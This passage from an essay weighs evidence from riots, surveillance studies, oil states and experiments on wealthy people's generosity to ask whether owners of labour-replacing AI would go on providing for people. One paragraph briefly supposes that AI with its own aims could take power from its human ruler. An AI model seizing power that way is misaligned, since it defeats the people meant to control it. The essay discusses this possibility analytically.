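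A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest. Voth told the American Economic Association that someone will always start trouble, so the question is why conditions allowed it to spread.

The army put the rioters down, and judges passed 252 death sentences, of which the government carried out 19. The riots may still have delayed the machines. The summary of an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, but the published article leaves out this result.

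The riots also frightened people who could vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. The Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform, won 42.9 percent of seats in 1830, before most of the riots, and 56.6 percent in 1831, in an election that was in effect a referendum on the Reform Act.

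Each nearby riot added 0.47 percentage points to the reformers' share in a constituency. Aidt and Franck say this explains about half of the national rise, although the 5.2 points they attribute to the riots are closer to two-fifths. Their other methods gave larger effects. The reformers' share was about 14 points higher in constituencies with more than one riot nearby than in otherwise similar constituencies. Because the riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, Aidt and Franck also used walking distance from there to predict how many riots each place had, and found an effect of 2.5 points per riot. Reassuringly, none of these methods linked the riots to the result of the 1830 election, which the riots could not have influenced.

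Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no detectable difference. Voters seem to have reacted to violence they saw for themselves, not to reports of it. Owners of AI who lived far from any unrest, or were well protected from it, might react as little as the distant voters did.

The labourers who rioted did not get the vote, because the reform left out most workers. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied how MPs voted in March 1831, when the Commons approved the bill by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part. Violence in towns had some influence, but they found no direct influence from violence in the countryside.

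Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power to prevent revolutions. In England, though, the threat worked partly through voters who were neither rulers nor rioters. An elected government in an automated economy would still have such voters, but a dictator with machine soldiers would not. English elites also prepared for the next revolt while making concessions. In the years after the reform, towns set up professional police forces, the largest new civil expense they had ever taken on.

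### Who would lead a revolt

The Swing rioters had no national leaders, and Turchin would not have expected them to overthrow anyone. In his theory, poverty makes people discontented, but a revolution also needs ambitious, educated people who expected a place in the elite and didn't get one. These people have the skills and contacts to organise everyone else. Turchin calls a surplus of them "elite overproduction".

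Turchin puts this into a formula:

political stress = popular discontent × elite competition × the state's financial trouble.

Because he multiplies the three, political stress more than triples if each rises by half. If nobody in the elite wants to fight the government, stress stays low no matter how poor the population is. Turchin points out that the farm horses in Leontief's comparison had no social power, so their disappearance caused no trouble.

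Earlier automation mostly hurt American men without degrees, who were not organised and ended up voting for populists. Turchin expects AI to be more dangerous because it threatens people with advanced degrees, above all young lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers for every 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates now start on around $190,000 a year, while about half start on around $60,000, many with debts of $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work.

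Even if Turchin is right, his theory gives rulers little reason to help the poor. A ruler who believed it could give well-paid jobs to a few hundred thousand disappointed lawyers and ignore everyone else. The danger might also pass. If AI did all legal work, law schools would eventually close, and a generation later fewer people would have the training or the frustrated ambitions that worry him. Turchin expects the shock to last about a decade.

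Critics of Turchin's method mainly object that a theory like this is easy to fit to the past. A researcher has to decide who belonged to the surplus elite of sixteenth-century France and turn patchy records into a number, usually knowing already whether a revolt followed. Many historians also doubt that such different upheavals belong to one cycle. Turchin's 2010 prediction that the United States would become unstable around 2020 impressed many people after that year's riots and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. But "instability" could describe many things, and one successful forecast is weak evidence for a theory that covers centuries.

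### Cameras that prevent protests

People with grievances and good leaders still have to gather, and AI may help police stop them. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI-tocracy* by matching records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of local unrest. The reports covered 9,267 incidents, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter.

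It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the police buy more where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which affects whether people protest in an area when others are protesting elsewhere in China. In areas where the police owned one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest had a quarter less effect on protests. Where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by agencies other than the police, such as public hospitals and schools.

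These effects are substantial, but they concern local protests under a government that was already strong. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later and assigned more of the new hires to desk jobs.

Language models could extend this kind of monitoring from faces to conversations. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned because their users had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users' promotional material described sending the results to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents who were watching protests abroad. Russia's Oculus project uses automated text detection to block material and monitor the people who share it. Neither example includes a measure of how much protest the monitoring prevented.

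A theory by the economist Timur Kuran, which Aidt and Franck use to explain how the Swing riots spread, suggests why identifying a few people could matter so much. Suppose 1,000 people hate their government. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, a third if two are, and so on, so all 1,000 end up protesting. But if the police identify and arrest the second person beforehand, the first protests alone and the other 998 stay home.

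A ruler may not see a revolt coming, because people who know that the state is watching hide their opinions. A population that looks content may need only one more protester to start a revolt. AI that could accurately infer people's real views from their behaviour would reduce this risk.

### Orders that people can refuse

Rulers can use surveillance to identify opponents, but someone still has to arrest them. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees for 16 million people, and many more informers, yet some 70,000 people still marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The government had assembled police and troops, but the local authorities decided not to use force. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

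Every ruler has depended on people in this way. One person cannot guard a border or collect a country's taxes, so rulers need others to carry out their orders. Soldiers may refuse to shoot because they have relatives in the crowd, or because they expect the government to fall and don't want to be on the losing side. Officials can refuse too. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920 and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, many civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week.

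Most soldiers obey most of the time. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government jailed him and used other commanders. But rulers cannot know in advance how many people will refuse, which gives them a reason to avoid orders that might test their soldiers' loyalty and restrains them even when nobody refuses.

Machines that reliably obeyed would remove this restraint. To repress people, rulers would then mostly need to buy the machines and keep a few engineers and commanders loyal.

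But those engineers and commanders would also be a danger to the ruler. Dictators have lost power to their own colleagues more often than to crowds, and an officer who could redirect the whole army with a password would be a more dangerous rival than one who had to persuade 10,000 men to follow him. A ruler could divide control so that no one could give an order alone, but then several people could each block one. Like feuding techno-lords, such rivals might seek public support if it still helped them win.

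Other states would also remain a threat. A foreign government could supply rebels with drones or break into the ruler's systems, even if it had no sympathy for the rebels. France, an absolute monarchy, helped the American colonists win their independence because it wanted to weaken Britain. Rebels might also have capable AI of their own, unless the ruler controlled nearly all the computers.

Finally, AI might not obey the ruler. Developers could build military AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the restraint that human soldiers provide, unless the ruler could retrain it. AI with its own aims could instead take power from the ruler, as military commanders took it from the Roman senators. That would end the elite's power but might not help anyone else.

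### People who are fed but powerless

The economist Noreena Hertz doubts that rulers could prevent unrest just by paying a basic income. She argues that people who are provided for but have no political power are unlikely to stay docile forever, and that a stipend can either pacify them or become "tinder for revolt".

Some historical evidence supports this. Free American colonists in the 1770s were among the best-fed people in the world and paid little tax to Britain, yet they went to war over taxes they had no vote on. Cederman and colleagues found that ethnic groups shut out of national government had more than three times the odds of entering a civil war, even after allowing for how rich they were. But the colonists had their own assemblies and militias, and ethnic groups often have leaders and territory. People living separately on state payments might have none of these.

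Losing work could make people angry even if they kept their income. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Only 26 percent of workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay. Most would leave if guaranteed their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. Among people who valued work for its purpose, company or status, those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were much more likely to think the political system was "rigged". The difference was smaller among people who worked mainly for money.

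These are opinions about politics, and someone who thinks the system is rigged may do no more than vote for a populist. Jacobs notes that welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by technology from voting for populists. People who had lost the vote would have to accept their situation or take a much larger risk to change it, and those with a comfortable allowance would have something to lose.

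Hertz's argument could also backfire. She wants people to have a say in how AI develops as well as a share of the income. But a ruler who agreed with her that payments would not keep people quiet, and who had cheap machine guards, might decide not to pay them.

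## What rulers of oil states do with people they do not need

Some governments already live on money that depends little on their people's work. Drago and Laine put oil's share of state revenue in Saudi Arabia at about 75 percent, and a strike by every teacher, shopkeeper and clerk in the country would barely reduce that oil income. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, meaning one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes. If the incentive version of the argument is right, the rulers of rentier states would neglect everyone who doesn't help to produce the oil or protect the regime. Some do, but others provide free hospitals, cheap housing and government jobs, so they must have some reason to pay besides tax revenue.

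### Three claims under one name

Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with plentiful natural resources to do worse than similar countries without them. People use "resource curse" to mean that resources slow economic growth, that they keep dictators in power, or that they leave ordinary people with worse schools and health. One of these claims can be true without the others. Qatar, for example, is very rich and its citizens live long lives, but they can't vote out the emir.

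The claim about growth matters least to the argument about AI, because labour-replacing AI is supposed to make economies grow. The claim about schools and health deals with redistribution, and the claim about dictators deals with sharing power.

*The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) tested all three on countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. Their GDP per head rose once extraction began and stayed higher in the long term. On average, education improved and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions got worse. This outcome is closer to the comfortable but powerless future that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to mass destitution.

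Many earlier studies found that natural resources harm health and education. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) point out that most of these studies are flawed because they compare countries with the same GDP. Suppose oil triples a poor country's GDP in ten years, and its schools go from terrible to fair. These studies would compare it with a country that took three generations to reach the same GDP and built good schools along the way. Oil would then appear to have harmed the first country's schools, even though it had improved them.

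### Why Oman built schools

Eibl and Hertog ask why some oil-rich rulers are generous and others are not. They open by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

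The contrast is real, but the figures exaggerate how much it shows about oil. Equatorial Guinea had almost no oil income until the mid-1990s, while Oman was exporting oil by 1967. The measures also differ, since infant mortality normally covers deaths before the age of one and child mortality covers deaths before five. If the labels are correct, Equatorial Guinea's record is worse than it looks. The 2010 figure is the most informative, because Equatorial Guinea still had a higher death rate than the sub-Saharan average of 89 after some fifteen years of large oil revenues.

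Oman's history is better evidence, because the country had oil for several years before its government spent much on the people. Sultan Said, who ruled until 1970, hated debt and distrusted schools. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. He allotted 75 percent of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

A rebellion began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to overthrow the sultan and the neighbouring monarchs. They complained that oil was making the country rich while the people stayed poor. When another group began attacking the army in the main part of the country in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

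Qaboos and the British thought development would prevent a revolution. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. Qaboos also kept building up the army, which still took 45 percent of a much larger budget in 1975. The rebels had lost by 1976.

Once Oman's rulers were frightened, they treated its people very differently, though the country had the same oil. Qaboos may simply have been kinder than his father, Said, but British officials had urged Said for years to build hospitals and schools, and they helped remove him only when they feared the rebels would win.

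### Which threats make rulers generous

Eibl and Hertog developed a general theory from this case. They expect the rulers of oil states to keep the money for themselves and a few allies unless an organised movement with mass support tries to take over the central government. Rulers can buy off rivals inside the palace one at a time, and a riot that ends in a week gives them no lasting reason to change. Separatists want their own state, so better schools are unlikely to satisfy them. A movement that wants to run the whole country has to win over the general public, and a ruler can compete for that support by building clinics.

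A ruler with oil can pay for both soldiers and clinics. Rulers without oil may also want to provide clinics, but they would have to tax somebody or take the money from the army.

Eibl and Hertog tested the theory with expert ratings of how seriously "anti-system movements" threatened each government. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person a year from oil. They compared each threatened country with a weighted mix of unthreatened countries whose schools or health care had followed a similar path before the threat arose, and tracked the difference over the next 15 years. The table gives the average effect on the percentage of children enrolled in secondary school.

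| Country | Movement's aim | Effect on enrolment, in percentage points | Threatened countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich | Take over the central government | +15.0 | 9 |
| Oil-rich | Separate from the country | +0.4 | 4 |
| Oil-poor | Take over the central government | −0.5 | 13 |
| Oil-poor | Separate from the country | −5.5 | 6 |

Only the first of these groups improved, as the theory predicts. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal in oil-rich countries that faced such movements. The number of countries is small, though, and only left-wing movements had a clear effect. Religious and fascist movements did not, perhaps because they demanded less redistribution, but there were too few of them to be sure.

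An underclass created by AI would fit this theory well. It would have no region of its own that could secede, and it would presumably want the central government to share the income from the machines. Oil-rich rulers have responded generously to movements of that kind, and a ruler with AI would have plenty of money to do the same.

But Eibl and Hertog also found that repression increased after every kind of threat, in countries with and without oil. Rulers who paid people also repressed them. Qaboos might have built fewer schools if repression alone had been cheap and certain to work.

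Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less than rulers without oil; they take that claim from earlier theories. Their results show that fear makes oil-rich rulers more generous, but not how badly those rulers would treat people if they had nothing to fear.

Small payments may also be worse than none. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that giving people a large share of oil income can prevent conflict, while giving them a small share can start one. Direct payments to people prevent conflict better than money sent to regional governments. This partly supports Hertz's warning that a stipend could be "tinder for revolt", but suggests that a generous stipend would be safer for rulers than a small one.

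### Does oil keep dictators in power?

The claim that oil makes countries less democratic has caused a longer argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil were less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Ross found some support for three explanations. Rulers with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less from them. They can also pay for more police and soldiers. And oil-based growth may not bring the social changes, such as better education and more specialised jobs, that seem to help democracy elsewhere.

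Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so they compared each country with itself over time, using records going back as far as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only 8 seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that resource wealth was not a curse on democracy.

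In reply, *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without much oil did so faster. After 1980, they became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Oil may therefore have slowed democratisation even in states that became more democratic.

The other reply is that governments in poor countries got a smaller share of oil profits before the 1970s. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and until about 1970 a handful of Western companies took much of the profit from oil in poor countries. Governments then seized the companies' local assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. They find a curse only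 after this change. They think governments' new wealth explains it, but say they cannot prove this.

The effect is modest in their main calculations. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by between 1 and 5 points out of 100 over five years, depending on the year they assume the curse began. They think this understates the drop in dictatorships, because the average includes democracies, which oil does not seem to affect.

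Researchers still disagree about oil's political effects. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. It seems likely that oil has helped dictators survive since the 1970s, though probably by less than the most famous examples suggest.

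If Andersen and Ross are right about the cause, it matters whether governments or companies collect the income from AI. A dictator who taxed AI companies heavily could spend the money on a basic income, but also on the secret police, or could send it abroad, as autocrats did with part of their oil windfalls. Leaving the money with the companies might not be safer. The old oil companies were mostly foreign and wanted cheap oil, whereas AI companies could be powerful in the country that governs them.

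### Democracies that found oil

The evidence on how oil affects existing democracies is more encouraging. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, studied what happened when the world price of a country's main export rose. A country's own politics rarely influences that price. Democracies did not change, but moderately autocratic countries became more autocratic. Deeply entrenched autocracies hardly changed, presumably because their rulers were already secure.

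Caselli and Tesei explain this with a model in which resource income makes office more valuable, so leaders spend more on buying votes or crushing opponents to keep it. Leaders accept fair elections if losing isn't too bad for them. A Norwegian minister who loses office can become a lawyer or join a company board, but in some countries politics is the only way to get rich. AI that replaced workers would make Norway more like those countries, because defeated politicians would have no careers to return to. Unless they were already rich, they would have a strong reason to hold on to office.

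Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied what happened in 12 developing countries after oil discoveries peaked. After the peak, a country finds less new oil each year, and its rulers may fight harder to control what remains. Like Eibl and Hertog, they compared each country with a weighted mix of similar ones. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their comparison. Cameroon, for example, scored −4 on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison scored 6. India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic beforehand, showed no detectable effect.

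Drago and Laine cite this research as showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while existing democracies escaped harm. The first claim is slightly too strong. Vietnam's score, for example, did not change, and the country did badly only because its comparison became more democratic. The second claim rests on two countries, India and Colombia, whose governments did not live on oil and still needed people to work and pay taxes. In the years before the peak, natural resources made up about 2 percent of India's GDP and 7 percent of Colombia's.

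Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When companies found large amounts of oil under the North Sea in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years and had honest officials and a free press. The government put much of the income into a fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it aims to spend only the fund's expected return. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion about whether democracy needs useful people relied heavily on this case, saying that every country that was already a rich democracy before it got rich from resources has stayed democratic, but admitted that Norway was the only such country.

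Norway shows that a country can stay democratic after finding oil, but one case is little evidence of how likely that is. If nine in ten such countries became dictatorships, Norway would still have had a one in ten chance of staying democratic. Britain and the Netherlands also stayed democratic after finding oil or gas, but it made up a smaller part of their economies. Even in Norway, oil supplies only about 30 percent of state revenue, by Drago and Laine's figure, so the government still depends on taxing other things.

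Venezuela, one of the poorer oil states, had held competitive elections for four decades, and depended heavily on oil, before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro turned it into an autocracy. The commenter's rule does not cover Venezuela, which had oil long before it had a stable democracy, but its history shows that long experience of elections is not always enough to prevent autocracy. *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson, 2023) describes Timor-Leste, another poorer country, as one of the most oil-dependent in the world, yet one that avoided the curse. Timor-Leste became independent only in 2002, so it had no long democratic tradition to protect it.

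### Jobs for people the state does not need

The Persian Gulf monarchies pay their citizens partly through government jobs. About four in five Kuwaitis with jobs work for the government, often for higher pay and shorter hours than private companies offer. Many government offices employ far more people than they have work for. The rulers could pump the oil without most of these employees but still pay them.

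This counts against the preference version of the argument and shows that a government can keep paying people for decades after their work stops mattering to its revenue. Rulers may prefer handing out jobs to handing out cash because they can give the best jobs to loyal families and threaten to dismiss critics. A job also gives people a routine and a title, which may make them less resentful than an allowance would.

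Gulf rulers seem to pay more when they are nervous. In January 2011, as protests spread from Tunisia, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and free basic food for more than a year, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. Within two months Saudi Arabia had announced roughly $130 billion of new spending, which included 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry. Many of the new jobs were in the security forces, so the package strengthened the state's means of repression as well as giving people benefits. Neither government faced an organised revolutionary movement, so rulers may respond to weaker threats than Eibl and Hertog's theory requires.

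Gulf governments became less generous when oil prices fell. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15 percent in 2020. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) describes experiments in which Qataris had to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of public spending. Their answers gave a clear order of priorities, and a ruler could use that order to decide which benefits to cut first.

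In the Gulf, what people receive depends much more on their citizenship than on how useful they are. Most of the workers the Gulf economies need are foreigners. They make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce, and they build the towers, drive the taxis and clean the houses. Many earn a few hundred dollars a month, and they have no vote and little prospect of citizenship. Employers can pay them so little because millions of others in South Asia and Africa would take their jobs. Citizens receive far more for work that the state could do without.

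### How far AI resembles oil

Oil-rich rulers depend on other people more than the owners of labour-replacing AI would. They need workers, even if foreign ones, and human soldiers, who could refuse to shoot. They also need customers in countries where people still earn wages. They often need foreign protection too, which can force them to share power. After Iraq conquered Kuwait in 1990, the exiled emir promised opposition leaders that he would restore the parliament he had dissolved. An American-led army put him back in power in 1991, and Kuwait held elections in 1992. A ruler with a strong enough machine army would not have to make such promises.

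Oil also runs out, or customers may stop wanting it, so its owners have a reason to educate people for other work. Saudi Arabia is trying to build new industries partly for this reason, and has let many more women take jobs. Drago and Laine expect no such pressure from AI, which keeps improving. But an oil field holds its value with little effort from its owner, while a rival's better AI can make an existing one nearly worthless within months. Owners of AI might therefore have to reinvest much more of their income than oil rulers do, leaving less to give away.

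Drago and Laine give three reasons why autocracies with AI would not follow Oman. The threat of revolt would restrain rulers' incentive to neglect people but not remove it. Rulers could go back to repression once the danger had passed, and AI surveillance and autonomous drones would protect them from most threats anyway.

Oman's history does not support their prediction that rulers would go back on their concessions. Its left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government kept providing schools and hospitals for decades. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes last because ending them would give opponents a cause to rally around. But this only restrains a ruler who fears those opponents. If machines could defeat any uprising, he could close schools as safely as he could refuse to build them, so the case against Oman's path depends almost entirely on the claim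 about surveillance and drones.

A more hopeful difference between AI and oil is that companies in a rich democracy own much of AI. The United States already has tax officials, courts and a pension system that tens of millions of voters depend on, while Equatorial Guinea had nothing comparable when its oil money arrived. China, the other main AI power, has a capable state but no competitive elections, so its people can take little comfort in the evidence from Norway or India.

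Even for the United States, the comparison with Norway leaves out the most important change, which is that labour-replacing AI would take away people's wages while bringing in new income. Oil added to what Norwegians earned from work, and they went on working, paying taxes and joining unions. No democracy has had voters who produce almost nothing, so we cannot learn from oil states whether such voters would keep their power.

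The Gulf states' treatment of foreigners may be a better guide to how AI wealth would be shared across borders. An American government that taxed AI companies might pay every American a generous income, since Americans vote. It would have much less reason to pay a call-centre worker in Manila who had lost her job to the same companies' AI.

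## What wealthy people want, from surveys, experiments and giving

The owner of an American AI company would need neither that call-centre worker's labour nor her vote. If the owner sent her money anyway, it would be out of goodwill (*G* in the earlier notation), which is assumed to be negative in the preference version of the argument. Researchers have tried to measure rich people's goodwill with surveys, games and misdelivered letters. Most of their subjects had a few million dollars, far less than someone who owned a tenth of the world's machines would have.

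### What rich Americans say about welfare

In 2011 the political scientists Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 rich people in the Chicago area with a median wealth of about $7.5 million. Of these, 17 percent thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52 percent of the general public. Eight percent thought the government should provide a job for anyone who couldn't find one, compared with 53 percent of the public. But 43 percent agreed that the government must make sure nobody goes without food, clothing or shelter, compared with 68 percent of the public.

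The sample is small and comes from one city, but these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The rich objected much more to heavy taxes and government jobs than to a minimum standard of living. Some of those who rejected the minimum may have thought that charity should provide it, or that a guarantee would stop people working. The second objection would make little sense once machines did all the work.

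*Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2023) used a larger and more varied sample. It surveyed 465 people from the top 5 percent, with a household income above $250,000 or at least $1 million in financial assets, and 417 from the rest of the population. An earlier version, *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?* (2019), gives the detailed results. The rich leaned against redistribution but were divided. Asked about the tax rate on top incomes, on a scale from −2 (much lower) to 2 (much higher), they averaged −0.37 and everyone else 0.11. Among those who voted in 2016, 47 percent of the rich and 37 percent of the others chose Donald Trump.

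### Dividing six dollars between strangers

A rich person who opposes taxes on the rich may just be protecting money, which would be evidence about *C*, the cost of paying, but not about *G*. Cohn and colleagues therefore also had people divide money that wasn't theirs. Two online workers spent five minutes correcting a list of ID numbers. One then got $6 and the other got nothing beyond a $1 fee, and each participant could move any whole number of dollars from the first worker to the second. Some participants learned that the $6 had gone to the better worker, and others learned that a random draw had decided who got it. In a mixed version, each worker had a 20 percent chance of losing their whole score to bad luck.

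| What decided who got the $6 | Share moved, top 5% | Share moved, others | Split it equally, top 5% | Split it equally, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 36.5% | 42.6% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Performance, with some bad luck | 27.4% | 32.9% | 27.5% | 37.8% |
| Performance | 23.8% | 26.3% | 9.0% | 17.8% |

The rich accepted more inequality than other people, but most showed no ill will towards the loser. When luck decided who got the money, seven in ten split it equally. A quarter of the rich left the unlucky worker with nothing, about twice the share among everyone else. According to the University of Michigan's *What the wealthy consider 'fair' may not be equal to others* (2023), these views about fairness explain up to a third of the gap in attitudes to tax. Trust in government explains none of it, because both groups had equally little trust in Washington.

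After full automation, people's incomes would depend mainly on what they happened to own. Most of the rich participants would presumably call that luck in the case of strangers, but they might not say so about their own fortunes. Participants who grew up in poorer families, or who made their money in business or investment, redistributed less to the losing worker than those born rich did. Those born rich behaved much like the average American. Nearly all the founders of AI companies made their own fortunes, so if the pattern holds for them, they will be less willing to share than heirs who are born rich. I would not put much weight on this, because the effect was modest and participants reported their own childhood circumstances.

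Richer people's opinions may also matter less than the ruling-class argument assumes. Maréchal, Cohn and Yusof (2024) found that the preferences of poorer people predicted redistribution better than those of the middle or the top, which surprised both experts and ordinary citizens. But those poorer people could withhold their labour, and labour-replacing AI would take away that leverage.

### When equality costs money

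The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) describes an experiment by Raymond Fisman and colleagues that compared 208 students at Yale Law School, where three of the nine Supreme Court justices had studied, with 309 Americans aged 40 or under. Each person divided money with an anonymous partner, and the price of giving changed from round to round. Giving up $1 might bring the partner $5 in one round and only 20 cents in another. When giving is expensive, people who care most about equality spend a larger share on the partner, because it takes more to keep the two of them level, while people who care most about the total spend a smaller share, because giving then reduces it.

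Almost 80 percent of the law students cared more about the total, compared with just under half of the other Americans. The students were also more often selfish, although Democrats outnumbered Republicans among them by more than ten to one. Daniel Markovits, one of the researchers, told Yale Daily News that this was "an eliteness effect", since Berkeley undergraduates and highly educated people with high incomes gave similar results (*Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*).

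A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog at Reason, objects that people can play to win in a game or a market and still vote for redistribution, as George Soros does. This is a good reason not to infer policy views directly from a game. Still, the choices in the game had some connection with life outside it, since students who cared more about the total were more likely to take jobs in the private sector than at nonprofits.

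Business students seem to be similar. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) reports that MBA students at an Ivy League university accept more inequality than average Americans and respond more strongly to the cost of redistribution. This could help people without wages. Taxes and benefits can discourage work, which is one of the main drawbacks of redistribution today, but that drawback would disappear if nobody's work mattered. Elites who dislike waste would then have less reason to object, though they could still argue that taxing machines leaves fewer machines next year.

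### Millionaires and misdelivered letters

*High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* describes a 2015 experiment by Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy in which bank customers with more than €1 million in liquid wealth divided €100 between themselves and another person. When that person earned less than €12,500 a year, the millionaires gave away about €71 on average. They gave less when the poorer person could reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

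So these millionaires were more generous to people who had no power over them, the opposite of what the incentive version predicts. But €100 means very little to a millionaire, and they knew researchers were recording their choices. If people hold the rich to higher standards, the rich have a reason to look generous when watched.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, got around this by testing people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They put misaddressed envelopes through the doors of 360 homes in a Dutch city. Half the households were rich, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and half were poor, with about €27,000. People could see through the thin paper that each envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either a banknote or a transfer card only the grandson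 could use.

Rich households sent on 81 percent of the envelopes and poor households 38 percent. The gap remained, at 86 percent against 48 percent, when the envelope held the card, which was useless to poor households, so a greater need for the cash does not seem to be the whole explanation. Poor households also returned fewer envelopes as more time passed after payday, which suggests that money worries made them less likely to do so. After allowing for this and for the distance to a mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found a gap of 31 percentage points. Earlier psychological studies had suggested that wealth makes people less considerate, but two attempts to replicate one of the best-known results had failed.

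However, returning a letter takes about three minutes, and it gives the grandson what already belongs to him rather than redistributing wealth. Someone who believes strongly in property rights would return the letter and vote against a wealth tax for the same reason.

PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* describes a study of 7,722 people in Germany, Poland, Sweden and the United States. Those of higher status gave more money to a stranger but spent less time on a tedious task to help one. An owner of AI could have machines do such tasks.

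### From rich people to rulers

None of these studies found that rich people generally want others to be poor, but most did not look for it. In 2001, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald looked for it by letting participants pay to destroy one another's winnings. A majority did so, and the richest players lost the most. Spite is evidently common, but in that experiment it was directed mainly at people who had more, which gives little support to the idea that the rich would pay to hurt the poor.

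A bigger difficulty is that all the participants lived among people they needed. The Dutch millionaires relied on nurses, shopkeepers and the police, and had learned their manners in a country where people expect neighbours to pass on misdelivered post. If Carvalho is right that sympathy grows out of dependence, that sympathy might fade over a generation or two of living with robots, and no experiment on today's rich can rule that out.

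The samples also contained few or no people with the power to rule. The United States has roughly 900 billionaires and more than six million households in the top 5 percent, so a random sample of 465 from those households would probably include no billionaires. The people who ended up controlling the machines would not be a random sample of billionaires either, since some would have fought for that control.

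### One percent of a much larger economy

If most owners have slight goodwill, the amount they would have to give matters. Scott Alexander calculated in *Open Thread 415* (January 2026) that if the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1 percent of wealth could keep people with no savings as well off as they are today. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government, so he expects the world to redistribute enough.

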